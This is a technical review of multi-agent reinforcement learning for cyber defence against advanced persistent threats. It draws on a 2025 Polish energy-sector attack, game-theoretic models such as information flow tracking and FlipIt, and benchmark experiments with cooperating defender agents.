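# Multi-agent deep reinforcement learning against advanced persistent threats: cooperative and adversarial methods and the evidence for them

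## Advanced persistent threats and how defence becomes a multi-agent learning problem

An advanced persistent threat (APT) is a capable attacker, often working for a state, that enters a computer network, hides there and moves in stages towards a chosen goal over weeks or months. Organisations defend themselves with human analysts and with playbooks, which are fixed rules that isolate or reinstall a machine when a known signature appears. Over roughly the last five years, researchers have tried to replace the playbook with reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. Because a network has many parts to guard and an opponent who reacts, much of this work uses multi-agent reinforcement learning, which trains several programs, or agents, at once. It is called "deep" when the agents are neural networks. The work is still at the research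 stage, and Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, know of no defender in production whose responses came from reinforcement learning.

### One campaign, stage by stage

On 29 December 2025, attackers tried to destroy data at a Polish combined heat and power plant that supplies nearly half a million customers. The same operation hit at least 30 wind and solar farms and a manufacturing company. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, one of Poland's national incident-response teams, traces the intrusion at the plant back to March. MITRE's *2025 Poland Wiper Attacks* (2026) describes the campaign using ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacker behaviour. In ATT&CK, a *tactic* is the attacker's goal at a given stage, such as privilege escalation, and a *technique* is a numbered method of achieving it.

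**Entry.** The earliest traces, left between March and May 2025, are remote-desktop logins to a jump host, a machine through which staff reach the internal network. The logins came from the address of a firewall at the network's edge. Logs from later in the year show how the attackers got through that firewall, which also ran the plant's virtual private network (VPN). Several VPN accounts had no second login factor, and some of them held stored passwords for the jump host. ATT&CK classifies this as External Remote Services (T1133) and Valid Accounts (T1078).

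The attackers could already get back in with working logins. For further persistence, they added a firewall rule that allowed any traffic to one device, turned off logging for that rule, and named it after an institution already in the configuration (Masquerading, T1036.005).

**Privilege escalation.** The attackers apparently tried to copy credentials from the memory of a Windows login process (OS Credential Dumping, T1003) about a month after reaching a domain controller, the server that manages accounts in a Windows network. The plant's endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which monitors behaviour on each machine, detected the attempt, but the attackers still copied the entire account database in the second half of July. There are no further traces until late 2025, and CERT Polska could not fully confirm that the same group was behind the activity in both periods.

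**Lateral movement.** The attackers moved from the jump host to other machines by remote desktop (T1021.001), which staff also used. They opened files on other systems from the domain controller, and most of those systems had "scada" in their names, a label for industrial control. They worked mainly during business hours.

**Impact.** On the morning of 29 December the attackers logged in through the VPN, reached a domain controller and placed a wiper, a program that destroys files, in a shared folder. They then used Group Policy, which pushes settings to Windows machines, to run it across the network (T1484.001 and T1485). Antivirus software missed the wiper, but the EDR software stopped it on more than 100 machines where it was already running. The EDR software detected it with canary files, which set off an alert when a program starts to alter them. A modified version failed later the same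 day.

The final stage succeeded at a smaller plant, which heats the homes of 50,000 people. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) reports that attackers shut down the plant's steam turbine and water treatment system. The operators reacted quickly enough to keep the outage short and the heat on. The attackers got in through a private mobile network, which was misconfigured so that any device on it could communicate with any other. CERT Polska knows of no earlier attack by that route, so a defender trained on past intrusions would not have encountered it.

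Sources disagree about who carried out the attack. The security company ESET (2026) attributes it with medium confidence to Sandworm, a group that MITRE links to Russian military intelligence. Other reports cited by MITRE point to Dragonfly, a group linked to the Russian security service FSB.

### What a defender can do, and what it costs

The plant's software raised an alarm months before the wiper ran. Someone has to decide how to respond to such an alarm, and every available response has a drawback whether or not the machine is compromised. TTCP's *CAGE Challenge 4*, a public simulator benchmark from a defence research partnership of five English-speaking countries, quantifies that choice. Its defenders can take the actions below. An agent must let each action finish before choosing another.

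| Action | Steps | Effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | 1 | Reports suspicious connections and processes; runs by default | Some alerts are false alarms from ordinary users |
| Analyse | 2 | Looks for malware files on one machine | The agent's time |
| Place a decoy | 2 | Starts a fake service that no honest user touches | The agent's time; attackers can probe for decoys |
| Remove | 3 | Stops processes that monitoring has flagged | The agent's time; unflagged processes survive |
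| Restore | 5 | Returns a machine to a known good state | Its users cannot work in the meantime |
| Block traffic | 1 | Closes the link between two zones of the network | Users who need the link cannot work |

The benchmark gives defenders no reward for catching an attacker. They start at zero and lose points when users cannot work or when the attacker does damage. During a mission, they lose ten points for each failed task in the mission's zone, the same as for a successful attack there, so a badly timed restore can lower their score as much as the intrusion. Rice and colleagues found an additional one-point penalty for every restore, which the benchmark's published reward tables omit.

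The benchmark's defensive actions suit some stages of the Polish campaign better than others. Blocking traffic between the VPN and the jump host would have stopped the attackers at entry, but it would also have locked out every employee who worked remotely. A decoy with "scada" in its name might have caught the attackers while they explored, and the canary files that stopped the wiper work on the same principle. Restoring machines after July would have done little good, because the attackers held the credentials for the whole domain and could log in again. Resetting passwords would fix this, but the benchmark has no such action. The attackers in Poland mostly logged in, whereas the benchmark's attacker spreads by exploiting flaws in network services (T1210).

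### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning treats defence as a long series of decisions. The *state* is the complete condition of the network at one moment, including which machines the attacker holds. The defender never sees the state. It receives an *observation*, such as a list of alerts, then chooses an *action*, and the environment returns a *reward*, here usually a penalty. The *policy* is the rule that turns observations into actions. Since one alert gives little information, a good policy usually depends on the *history* of observations and actions. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, notes that policies which react only to the latest observation can be arbitrarily worse than policies with a memory. For example, a defender without memory could not connect an intruder's theft of passwords in July to their use in December.

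Training aims to maximise the *discounted return*, the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a penalty 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its full value, but with γ = 0.9 it counts for less than 0.003%, so the agent has practically no reason to prevent it. An APT can wait a long time before doing damage, so the choice of γ can determine whether the defender has any reason to act on early warnings.

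Many studies in this field train their agents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO trains a policy together with a *critic*, which predicts the return from the current situation. An action's *advantage*, Â, is how much better it turned out than the critic predicted. Training should make actions with a positive advantage more likely, but a large change based on one batch of experience can ruin the policy. PPO therefore computes the ratio ρ of an action's new probability to its old one, and maximises the average of min(ρÂ, clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε)Â), where clip keeps the ratio between 1−ε and 1+ε, and ε is typically 0.2. Suppose the policy restored a machine with probability 10% and this turned out better than predicted. Raising the probability then increases the objective only up to 12%.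 If it turned out worse than predicted, lowering the probability increases the objective only down to 8%. The algorithm runs the current policy in several copies of the simulator, trains on the results in several passes, and repeats the process with the updated policy. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with clipping at 0.2, and −0.39 without clipping.

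Agents fail many times while they learn, so they train in simulators, where their failures can't cause the loss of a real power plant.

### Teams: the Dec-POMDP

A single agent that controls a whole network has to choose among all combinations of actions on all machines, and needs every observation in one place. Many designs therefore split the network among several defenders, each with its own zone. The standard model of such a team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Following Amato, it is a tuple ⟨I, S, {Aᵢ}, T, R, {Ωᵢ}, O, H, γ⟩:

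- I is the set of agents and S the set of states, with a probability distribution over starting states.
- Aᵢ is the set of actions open to agent i. One action from each agent makes up the joint action a.
- T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the network moves from state s to state s′ after joint action a.
- R(s, a) is the reward, a single number that the whole team shares.
- Ωᵢ is the set of observations agent i can receive, and O gives the probability of each combination of observations.
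- H is the number of steps in an episode and γ the discount factor. Most work needs only one of the two.

A solution gives each agent a policy that uses only its own history. Finding the best set of policies is NEXP-complete, which in practice means that the effort grows doubly exponentially in the worst case. For example, an agent with two actions and two possible observations can face 31 different histories over five steps, which gives 2³¹ possible policies, about two billion. A team of five such agents has 2¹⁵⁵ joint policies, a number with 47 digits, and a CAGE Challenge 4 episode is much longer, at 500 steps. Deep learning searches for a good joint policy but doesn't guarantee the best one. The most common approach is *centralised training for decentralised execution*, in which the algorithm may use all the information in the simulator during training, but each agent acts alone afterwards.

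### Opponents: the stochastic game

A *stochastic game*, also called a Markov game, can include an attacker with its own aims because each player has a separate reward function, whereas a Dec-POMDP has a single reward shared by all agents. Palmer, Parry and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Operations*, define a stochastic game as a tuple (n, S, A, P, R), with n players, states S, joint actions A, transition probabilities P, and reward functions R, where Rₚ is the reward function for player p. Adding observations makes the game partially observable, and a partially observable game in which all players receive the same reward is a Dec-POMDP.

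How well a policy does in a game depends on the opponent. A *best response* is the policy that does best against a given opponent. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of policies in which no player gains by changing its own policy alone. A two-player game is *zero-sum* if one player's gain is always the other's loss.

In a simple example, an attacker can strike one of two servers and the defender can guard only one. An unguarded strike earns the attacker 3 points on the first server and 1 on the second, a guarded strike earns nothing, and the defender loses whatever the attacker gains. At equilibrium, the defender guards the first server three-quarters of the time and the attacker strikes that server a quarter of the time. The defender's expected loss is then 0.75 points, and neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Cybersecurity* (Landolt,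 Würsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the general condition. If x and y are the attacker's and defender's probabilities of choosing each action, and E(x, y) is the attacker's expected payoff, then at the solution max_x min_y E(x, y) = min_y max_x E(x, y). This means the expected payoff is the same whichever side commits to its probabilities first.

Real defence is only roughly zero-sum. Restoring a machine needlessly hurts the defender without helping the attacker. Many papers nevertheless count the defender's loss as the attacker's gain, because zero-sum games are far easier to solve.

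### The two paradigms, and why a fixed attacker is easier

The *cooperative paradigm* trains several defenders that share a reward, with the attacker as a fixed part of the environment. The *adversarial paradigm* trains attacker and defender policies against each other. The two can be combined. Landolt and colleagues describe a set-up in which several attackers jointly maximise a reward that several defenders jointly minimise.

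The cooperative paradigm leaves out an attacker that adapts to the defenders. In *TRIDENT*, Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues (2026) write the transition function of existing benchmarks as T(s′ | s, a, c), where c is the attacker's program. In nearly all evaluations of learned defenders, c is a fixed, hand-written script. Such an attacker may act randomly, but its probabilities stay the same whatever the defenders do. Training therefore has a fixed target, the best response to c, and experience from early in training remains a valid sample of how the computer network behaves. The defenders also don't need to be unpredictable, since, as Amato notes, every Dec-POMDP has an optimal deterministic joint policy.

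In the two-server example, a defender trained against a script that always attacks the first server learns always to guard that server, and it scores perfectly. A best-responding attacker attacks the second server instead and gains 1 point every time, 0.25 more than the equilibrium allows. That difference is the defender's *exploitability*, and more test runs against the script would not reveal it.

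If the attacker learns as well, c changes during training and T changes with it. The defender's environment becomes *non-stationary*: the same action in the same state no longer has the same effect as it did a thousand episodes earlier. In the example, a defender that guards the first server drives the attacker to the second. The defender follows, and the attacker returns to the first. If each side responds only to the other's latest policy, this cycle continues indefinitely. The defender's score may fall because the defender has got worse or because the attacker has got better, and the score alone doesn't show which.

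Teams have a milder form of this problem. *Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that each agent influences the learning of the others as well as the environment, so each must adapt to teammates whose behaviour is still changing. The problem is milder because teammates learn to increase a shared reward and centralised training can take their actions into account, whereas an opponent learns to exploit the defender's greatest weaknesses.

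### Three uses of "multi-agent"

Papers on this subject use the word "multi-agent" for three different things, and a result about one of them says little about the others.

In some papers, "multi-agent" means a team of defenders, each responsible for part of a network. The difficulty is coordinating with partial information, and the attacker usually follows a script. In other papers, it means an attacker and a defender that both learn. There may be only one agent on each side, and the difficulty is responding strategically to an opponent that adapts.

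The remaining use is an ensemble of detectors, in which several classifiers examine the same network traffic or log entries and vote on whether they show an attack. Even when the classifiers are trained with rewards, their votes typically don't affect the network or the next log entry. High accuracy in such a study is therefore evidence that the detectors can recognise an intrusion, not that they can stop one. At the plant in Poland, the software recognised the attempted credential theft, but the attackers still took the whole account database.

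### What each kind of evidence can support

Rice and colleagues observe that almost all the evidence for learned defence comes from simulators and small testbeds. Studies in these settings differ a good deal in what they can establish.

A theorem covers every attacker that satisfies its assumptions, so its relevance depends on whether real APTs satisfy them. An experiment against a scripted attacker supports only the claim that a training method can find a good response to that script under that simulator's rewards. When attacker and defender train together, the result shows how well the defender performs against the opponents that training produced. Computing an equilibrium can estimate the most that any attacker in the modelled game could gain, but this estimate does not cover attackers with moves outside the model. One way to compute an equilibrium is double oracle, which repeatedly adds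 each side's best response to a small game.

Tests against held-out attackers, which the defenders never met in training, come closest to the situation of the smaller Polish plant. They are better at showing that a defence can fail than at showing that it is strong, because a defence that stops ten such attackers may still fail against an eleventh. Benchmark audits check whether a difference between two scores is meaningful, rather than testing a new defence.

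Recorded attacks contain real attacker behaviour, which simulators can only imitate, but a recording cannot react to changes in the defence. The Polish logs show what the attackers did while their VPN accounts kept working, but not what they would have tried next if the plant had cut those accounts off in May. Researchers can test how an attacker responds to such a change on emulated networks, where real software runs on virtual machines, though only with an attacker they have built or hired.

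## Theory: game models of APTs and what their theorems guarantee

Researchers have proved results about APT defence only in models small enough to write out in full. One represents how an attacker's data moves through a single computer. Another, called FlipIt, represents only who controls a resource, for how long and at what cost, without modelling the network.

### The information flow tracking game

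Dynamic information flow tracking (DIFT) detects attacks by tagging data from suspect sources, such as network connections. The tag passes to whatever that data touches, and the defender inspects tagged data at chosen points. Inspection uses memory and processing time, and harmless data usually far outnumbers malicious data, so the defender can't inspect everything. *A Reinforcement Learning Approach for Dynamic Information Flow Tracking Games* (Sahabandu, Moothedath and colleagues, 2020) models the choice of where to inspect as a stochastic game between one defender and one attacker.

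The players move on an information flow graph. Its nodes are the programs, files and network sockets of a computer, and an edge joins two nodes if data can pass from one to the other. The attack has several stages, each with its own target nodes. A state consists of the current stage and the node that the attacker's data has reached. The game starts in a separate state, s₀, in which the attacker chooses an entry point.

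At each step the attacker moves to a neighbouring node or gives up. At the same time, the defender inspects one neighbouring node, or none to save resources. If the two choose different nodes, the attacker's move succeeds. If they choose the same node, the move succeeds only if the inspection misses the attack, which happens with a probability that depends on the node. If the inspection detects the attack, the game returns to s₀. It also returns there when the attacker gives up or reaches the final target. The model uses these returns to represent persistence.

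Missed detections therefore enter the model as probabilities, whereas false alarms enter only as a cost. An unnecessary inspection never takes a machine offline, as a needless restore does in CAGE Challenge 4. Sahabandu and colleagues used these rewards in their test, for stages one, two and three:

| Event | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Defender catches the attacker | +40, +80, +120 | −20, −40, −60 |
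| Attacker reaches the stage's target | −30, −60, −90 | +20, +40, +60 |
| Attacker gives up | +30, +50, +70 | −30, −50, −70 |
| Defender inspects a node | −1, −2, −3 | 0 |

These rewards have two odd features. The attacker loses more by giving up than by getting caught at the same stage, so it has little reason to quit. The published formula also penalizes the defender for a lost target only if the defender inspected nothing on that step. A defender next to the final target can therefore avoid a 90-point loss by taking a 3-point penalty for inspecting the wrong node. The convergence proof requires only that the rewards be finite, so it holds whether or not they reflect what a defender wants.

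Each player maximises its long-run average reward per step, ρ. Unlike the discounted return, this average gives late penalties full weight, so it suits games in which the attacker waits. The solution is an *average-reward Nash equilibrium*, a Nash equilibrium with ρ as each player's payoff. Average-reward games don't always have a known equilibrium, so Sahabandu and colleagues assume that the graph has no cycles. The attacker then runs out of new nodes after finitely many moves, and play always returns to s₀. A 1971 theorem by Matthew Sobel guarantees an equilibrium for such games. Real graphs have cycles, for example when a program reads a file and writes back to it, but a standard conversion removes them while keeping the record of what influenced what. Weininger, Grover and colleagues (2021), in *Guaranteed Trade-Offs in Dynamic Information Flow Tracking Games*, drop the no-cycle assumption.

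For a related version in which the players take turns, *Dynamic Information Flow Tracking for Detection of Advanced Persistent Threats* (Moothedath, Sahabandu and colleagues, 2020) proves that solving a minimum-cut problem yields an equilibrium. Among the sets of edges whose removal separates the entry points from the targets, a minimum cut has the lowest total weight, which here reflects the resources needed for inspection. An analyst could read the cut directly as a list of places to inspect.

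### Learning the equilibrium

Neither player knows how often inspections miss, so the algorithm, RL-ARNE, learns from simulated play. For each player k it stores a value v(s) for every state, an estimate of ρ, and a table of action probabilities. One iteration runs as follows:

1. Draw an action for each player from its current probabilities, and observe the next state s′ and both rewards.
2. Compute each player's prediction error, φ = r − ρ + v(s′) − v(s). It serves as a one-step estimate of the advantage.
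3. Adjust v(s) in proportion to φ, and move ρ towards the running average of the rewards.
4. For the action each player took, update a running estimate, ε, of the *sum* of both players' prediction errors.
5. Raise that action's probability if ε is positive and lower it if ε is negative, by an amount proportional to |φ| and to the square root of the current probability. Then adjust the probabilities so that they still add up to one.

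The sum in step 4 comes from the definition of equilibrium. At an equilibrium, no action yields more than the value of the state, and every action a player uses yields exactly that value. RL-ARNE adds up how far the actions in use fall short of it, across both players, and tries to bring the total to zero.

The step sizes are chosen so that values change fastest, average rewards more slowly and policies slowest. Each player's values have therefore almost settled before the opponent's policy changes appreciably. This is how the proof deals with the problem of two learners who keep adjusting to each other's latest policy.

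The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, finite rewards and play that always returns to a common set of states. The step sizes must add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number, and the policy step sizes must become negligible relative to the others. Under these conditions, the policies converge with probability one to an average-reward Nash equilibrium. Sahabandu and colleagues extend the result to any number of players. They do not bound the number of iterations, and if a game has several equilibria, the theorem doesn't determine which one the algorithm finds.

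Step 4 also requires the attacker to share its prediction errors with the defender. No real attacker would do this, so Sahabandu and colleagues specify that training happens offline. The simulator needs a miss rate for each node to generate s′, even though the players don't know these rates. In practice, RL-ARNE therefore computes an equilibrium against a simulated attacker whose rewards the researchers chose.

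### The test on a logged attack

The test data came from a Linux computer under a ransomware attack that encrypted and deleted the home directory. The graph built from its logs had 173 nodes and 2,426 edges. Sahabandu and colleagues reduced it to 18 nodes and 29 edges by merging duplicate edges, merging files in the same directory, and keeping only nodes on paths between the attack's entry points and its targets. They label the attack's three stages privilege escalation, lateral movement and encryption, although the lateral movement took place within one machine.

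Over 2.5 million iterations, the prediction errors came very close to zero and the average rewards levelled off. However, the theorem doesn't cover this run, because the proof requires the step sizes for the policy to shrink faster than those for the average reward, and after the first 7,000 iterations the published step sizes do the opposite. The run is still encouraging evidence that the algorithm works on a small graph.

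The equilibrium defender also earned a higher average reward than two simpler defenders, one that picked actions uniformly at random and one that always inspected a target when the attacker was next to it. The attacker kept its equilibrium policy against all three. By definition, no defender can do better against that policy than the equilibrium defender, so the comparison mostly confirms that the algorithm had converged. A more informative experiment would have let the attacker find a best response to each defender. The recording supplied only the map for this game, and the attacker's behaviour came from the algorithm.

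### FlipIt: paying for control

Both players see the current state in the DIFT game, but in *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) they see almost nothing. Two players compete for one resource, such as a password, a machine or an entire network. Either can move at any time to seize it, at a cost, and finds out who held it only by moving. For the defender, a move might be a password reset or a reinstallation. A player's *benefit* is the fraction of time it controls the resource, minus its cost per move times its rate of moving.

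In the simplest version both players move at regular intervals from a random starting time. Let the defender move α₀ times a day at cost k₀, and the attacker α₁ times a day at cost k₁. If the defender moves at least as often, the attacker moves in a fraction α₁/α₀ of the intervals between the defender's moves, and on average holds the resource for half of such an interval. The benefits are therefore:

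Defender: β₀ = 1 − α₁/(2α₀) − k₀α₀

Attacker: β₁ = α₁/(2α₀) − k₁α₁

Van Dijk and colleagues prove that when the defender's cost per move, k₀, is lower than the attacker's, k₁, the defender's equilibrium move rate is α₀ = 1/(2k₁) and the attacker's is α₁ = k₀/(2k₁²). Suppose a reset costs the defender the value of one day of control, and a break-in costs the attacker the value of 1.5 days. The defender then resets every 3 days and the attacker breaks in every 4.5 days. The defender holds the resource two-thirds of the time and its resets cost a third of a day's value per day, so its net benefit is 1/3. The attacker's net benefit is zero because its costs equal its gain.

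The table gives this case and four variations. The first four rows follow from the formulas and theorems, and the last comes from a simulation by van Dijk and colleagues.

| Defender's resets | Attacker | Defender's benefit | Attacker's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 3 days | Moves every 4.5 days | 0.33 | 0 |
| Every 3 days | Moves every 3 days | 0.17 | 0 |
| Every 3 days | Learns when the last reset happened | −0.33 | 0.50 |
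| At random, every 1.5 days on average | Learns when the last reset happened | 0.33 | 0 (drops out) |
| After a 1.6-day wait plus a random delay of 1.1 days on average | Learns when the last reset happened | 0.63 | 0 (drops out) |

The second row shows a weakness of equilibria in games that are not zero-sum. In a zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy guarantees the defender at least the equilibrium value against every attacker in the model. Here the equilibrium guarantees only that the attacker can't gain by deviating. An attacker who breaks in every 3 days instead of every 4.5 loses nothing and halves the defender's benefit. The DIFT game isn't zero-sum either, so its equilibrium defender has the same problem when an attacker values damage more than the chosen rewards reflect.

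In the third row, the attacker also learns the time of one reset, which lets it predict all later ones and break in immediately after each. Van Dijk and colleagues regard this as realistic, because an attacker can keep trying a stolen password and notice when it stops working. The intruders at the Polish plant could have done this, since they held working VPN passwords. The equilibrium theorem remains true, but it doesn't apply to this attacker. Random timing restores the defender's benefit because knowing the time of the last reset no longer helps the attacker predict the next.

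In the last two rows the attacker drops out because breaking in is no longer worthwhile. A state-backed group may not make this calculation, or may value control far more than the defender assumes. FlipIt also rewards players in proportion to how long they hold control, and van Dijk and colleagues intend it for attackers who want lasting control rather than a single mission. The Polish attackers, however, needed only one morning of control to run the wiper.

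### Assumptions that recur

*Recent Developments in Game-Theory Approaches for the Detection and Defense* (2023), a systematic review of 48 journal articles on APTs published between 2017 and 2022, notes that standard game theory commonly assumes rational players. The reviewers consider the usual fixed and randomised strategies unrealistic for APTs because their human operators can be irrational and unpredictable. Some of the articles instead model players with limited reasoning or a distorted sense of risk. About 29% of the articles use *Bayesian* games, in which a player is unsure of its opponent's type and assigns a probability to each possibility.

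Collins, Xu and Brown (2024), in *Game-Theoretic Cybersecurity*, recorded the assumptions of 80 papers, 26 of them about APTs. Counting their entries for those 26 gives the following picture, with the two models above for comparison:

| Assumption | APT papers, out of 26 | DIFT game | Basic FlipIt |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attacker and one defender | 22 | Yes | Yes |
| Defender knows the attacker's payoffs | 20 | Yes | Yes |
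| Defender observes the state or the history of play | 11 | Yes | No |
| Defender knows every action open to the attacker | 26 | Yes | Yes |

Full observation is less common than the other assumptions, largely because many of these papers build on FlipIt. Five of the 26 allow for a defender who doesn't know the attacker's payoffs, and a sixth partly does. All 26 assume that the defender knows every action available to the attacker.

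### Whether the premises survive in a real network

The DIFT theorem doesn't cover deep networks, because its proof depends on a table with a separate entry for every state. The test graph needs at most 55 states, since the attacker's data is in one place at a time. A defender who must track which of 50 machines are compromised faces 2⁵⁰ combinations, and needs a neural network to generalise across them. The proof also requires each round of updates to bring the value estimates closer to their true values. This may not happen with a neural network, because learning from one state changes its outputs for others. PPO also trains its policy and critic together, without the widening gap between their step sizes that the proof needs. A study that trains with PPO therefore can't cite this theorem as a guarantee, although the method may still work.

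FlipIt's theorems don't involve learning, so they guarantee nothing about a program that learns when to move. *QFlip* (2019) describes such a program, analyzes it theoretically against opponents who move at regular intervals, and tests it experimentally against other kinds.

In the DIFT game, the defender can't tell malicious data from harmless data, yet its policy depends on a state that includes the attacker's position and stage. A real defender observes this state only partially and has to infer both from its history of alerts. A game of unlimited length has infinitely many possible histories, so a finite table can't list an action for each one. The basic FlipIt theorem avoids this problem because its players receive no information, but it does so by reducing the network to a single resource that one side or the other controls completely.

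Both models also optimistically assume that a successful response undoes the attacker's progress. In the DIFT game, catching the attacker sends it back to the start, and in FlipIt, a defender's move always recovers the resource. At the Polish plant, however, detection did not end the attackers' access. Van Dijk and colleagues sketch an extension in which a low-effort patch fails against a previously unknown exploit and only a full reinstallation works, but their theorems concern the basic game.

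**Unknown attack actions.** An equilibrium guarantee covers only the strategies in the model. In the two-server example from the introduction, the defender's equilibrium policy limits the expected loss to 0.75 points. Suppose the defender left a third server, worth 2 points, out of the model. The policy never guards it, so an attacker who finds it takes 2 points every time. A longer training run or a better algorithm would give the same policy, because the calculation was correct for the model.

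Some models allow for more uncertainty. *Defending Against Advanced Persistent Threats using Game-Theory* (Rass, König and Schauer, 2022) allows for unknown incentives and for doubt about how far the attacker has got. *BG-FlipIn* (2025) extends FlipIt to a Bayesian game with insiders. Collins and colleagues recommend that defenders reason over a collection of possible action sets, each corresponding to a different set of vulnerabilities that the attacker might know. These approaches widen the range of attackers that a theorem can cover, but the modeller still has to specify the possibilities. A model would have covered the attack on the smaller Polish plant only if its designers had included the private mobile network.

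## Small controlled experiments on how defenders learn to cooperate

No theorem in the previous section covers a team of defenders run by neural networks, so only experiments can show whether such defenders learn to cooperate. The studies in this section keep the attacker's script fixed and vary how the defenders train. All use CybORG, the simulator used in the CAGE Challenges, and most simulate computer networks of about a dozen machines or fewer.

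### The credit-assignment problem

Suppose defenders A and B each guard one zone of a network. An intruder holds a machine in A's zone, and B's zone is clean. Each defender can restore a machine or wait. A restore costs 1 point in A's zone and 2 points in B's, and leaving the intruder in place costs 5. Both defenders receive only the total:

| | B waits | B restores |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | −5 | −7 |
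| A restores | −1 | −3 |

B should wait, because its restore lowers the team's score by 2 points whatever A does. If both defenders wait early in training, the team scores −5. Later, when A has learned to restore and B tries a restore as well, the team scores −3. A's restore added 4 points and B's removed 2, but to B, its own restore seems to have gained 2 points. If A's behaviour stayed the same, B could correct this mistake by averaging over many attempts, but A is learning too.

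*Learning Cyber Defence Tactics from Scratch with Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wiebe, 2023) describes the "lazy agent", one consequence of the credit-assignment problem. A weak defender keeps receiving reward for its teammate's good play, so it stops looking for better actions.

### Ways to train a team

The simplest approach ignores the problem. In independent Q-learning (IQL), each defender i estimates Qᵢ(o, a), the return it expects if it takes action a after observation o. After each step it updates the estimate:

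Qᵢ(o, a) ← (1 − α)Qᵢ(o, a) + α[r + γ max Qᵢ(o′, a′)]

Here r is the shared reward, o′ is the next observation, α is the learning rate, and the maximum is over the next action a′. In practice a neural network replaces the table of values. In independent PPO (IPPO), each defender likewise trains its own policy and critic on its own observations. In both methods a defender treats its teammates, who are still learning, as part of the environment.

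Value decomposition splits the team's value into one part per defender. Value-decomposition networks (VDN) assume that the parts add up:

Q_total = Q₁(o₁, a₁) + … + Qₙ(oₙ, aₙ)

Training compares Q_total with the shared reward and passes the error back to every part. In the example, the sum fits all four scores if A's values are −5 for waiting and −1 for restoring, and B's are 0 for waiting and −2 for restoring. B's own values now show that when B restores, it lowers the score by 2 points.

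A sum can't represent every situation. Suppose the intruder holds a machine in each zone and returns from one to the other unless both defenders restore in the same step. A restore is then worth a lot if the teammate also restores, and nothing otherwise. QMIX handles this case by replacing the sum with a small neural network, the mixing network, whose weights depend on the state of the whole system. It requires only that

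∂Q_total/∂Qᵢ ≥ 0 for every defender i,

so a higher value for one defender never lowers the team's value. Each defender can therefore choose its own best action without consulting the others, and the team can discard the mixing network after training. However, QMIX can't exactly represent a case in which a defender's better action depends on what its teammate does in the same step. For example, two defenders might both be able to block the same link, where one block stops the attack and a second only adds a penalty.

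Another approach gives the critic more information than the policies have. Wang and Dechene (2024), in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic in Autonomous Cyber Defense*, write the update direction for defender i's policy πᵢ as

gᵢ = E[∇ log πᵢ(aᵢ | oᵢ) Â],

where the advantage Â comes from a critic that receives all the defenders' observations. Multi-agent PPO (MAPPO) uses this advantage in PPO's clipped objective. The critic's predictions improve, but the credit-assignment problem remains. If A and B both choose at random in the example, the critic predicts the average score of −4. When both restore and score −3, each gets an advantage of +1, including B, whose restore was a mistake. MADDPG, a method for policies that always choose the same action in the same situation, goes further by giving each critic all the defenders' actions as well. Its critic can compare −3 with −1, the scores for B's two options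 when A restores.

With all of these methods, the defenders act alone after training. Differentiable inter-agent learning (DIAL) lets them send each other messages. At each step, a defender's network produces a message along with its action values, and the message becomes an input to its teammates' networks at the next step. During training the message is a real number, so a teammate's error can flow back through it and adjust the sender's network. After training, the system rounds each message to 0 or 1.

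### Learned teams against a heuristic

Two master's theses at the Royal Military College of Canada provide much of the early evidence. Wiebe's thesis, from March 2023, introduced CyMARL, a version of CybORG for teams that defend office networks. These networks had 5, 10 or 13 machines, with one defender per subnet. The scripted attacker started on a user's machine and had one of three goals: keeping access to machines (confidentiality), altering files (integrity) or overloading machines (availability).

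Wiebe trained IQL and QMIX teams five times in each of the nine scenarios, for a million steps per run. The baseline team followed hand-written rules and usually responded to an alarm by restoring the machine. Its alarms were exact because they came from the simulator's true state, whereas the learned teams had to interpret lists of processes and sessions. The table gives mean scores and standard deviations.

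| Attacker's goal | Network | IQL | QMIX | Heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Small | −223.1 ± 42.5 | −221.5 ± 7.3 | −225.1 ± 11.0 |
| | Medium | −75.8 ± 11.4 | −74.3 ± 12.4 | −79.5 ± 37.9 |
| | Large | −42.1 ± 4.9 | −40.6 ± 6.6 | −44.9 ± 24.4 |
| Integrity | Small | −119.3 ± 15.5 | −37.0 ± 13.1 | −117.2 ± 63.0 |
| | Medium | −14.4 ± 3.2 | −15.6 ± 3.9 | −14.9 ± 13.3 |
| | Large | −12.6 ± 1.6 | −11.2 ± 1.6 | −12.2 ± 6.1 |
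| Availability | Small | −57.2 ± 53.5 | −30.8 ± 4.6 | −197.0 ± 15.3 |
| | Medium | −38.5 ± 6.6 | −32.5 ± 6.2 | −38.8 ± 27.4 |
| | Large | −24.7 ± 1.9 | −21.8 ± 2.5 | −25.0 ± 10.2 |

QMIX beat the heuristic in eight of the nine scenarios and IQL beat it in seven, but most of the margins were small. In seven scenarios, QMIX and the heuristic were less than 7 points apart, which is within the heuristic's standard deviation. QMIX won by a wide margin only on the small network, against the integrity and availability attackers. There the heuristic reacted only after the attacker had altered a file or started to overload a machine, while the learned teams mostly ended the attacker's sessions before that. A heuristic that responded to the first hostile session would have been a harder test.

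QMIX also scored higher than IQL in eight of the nine scenarios, though usually by less than one standard deviation. Wiebe attributes the small margins to each defender having its own subnet, where it could do well without coordinating. Centralized training made a clearer difference when Wiebe added decoys, which help only if the attacker later tries to exploit one. With decoys, QMIX's score on the large confidentiality scenario improved from −40.6 to −33.2, while IQL's stayed at about −42.

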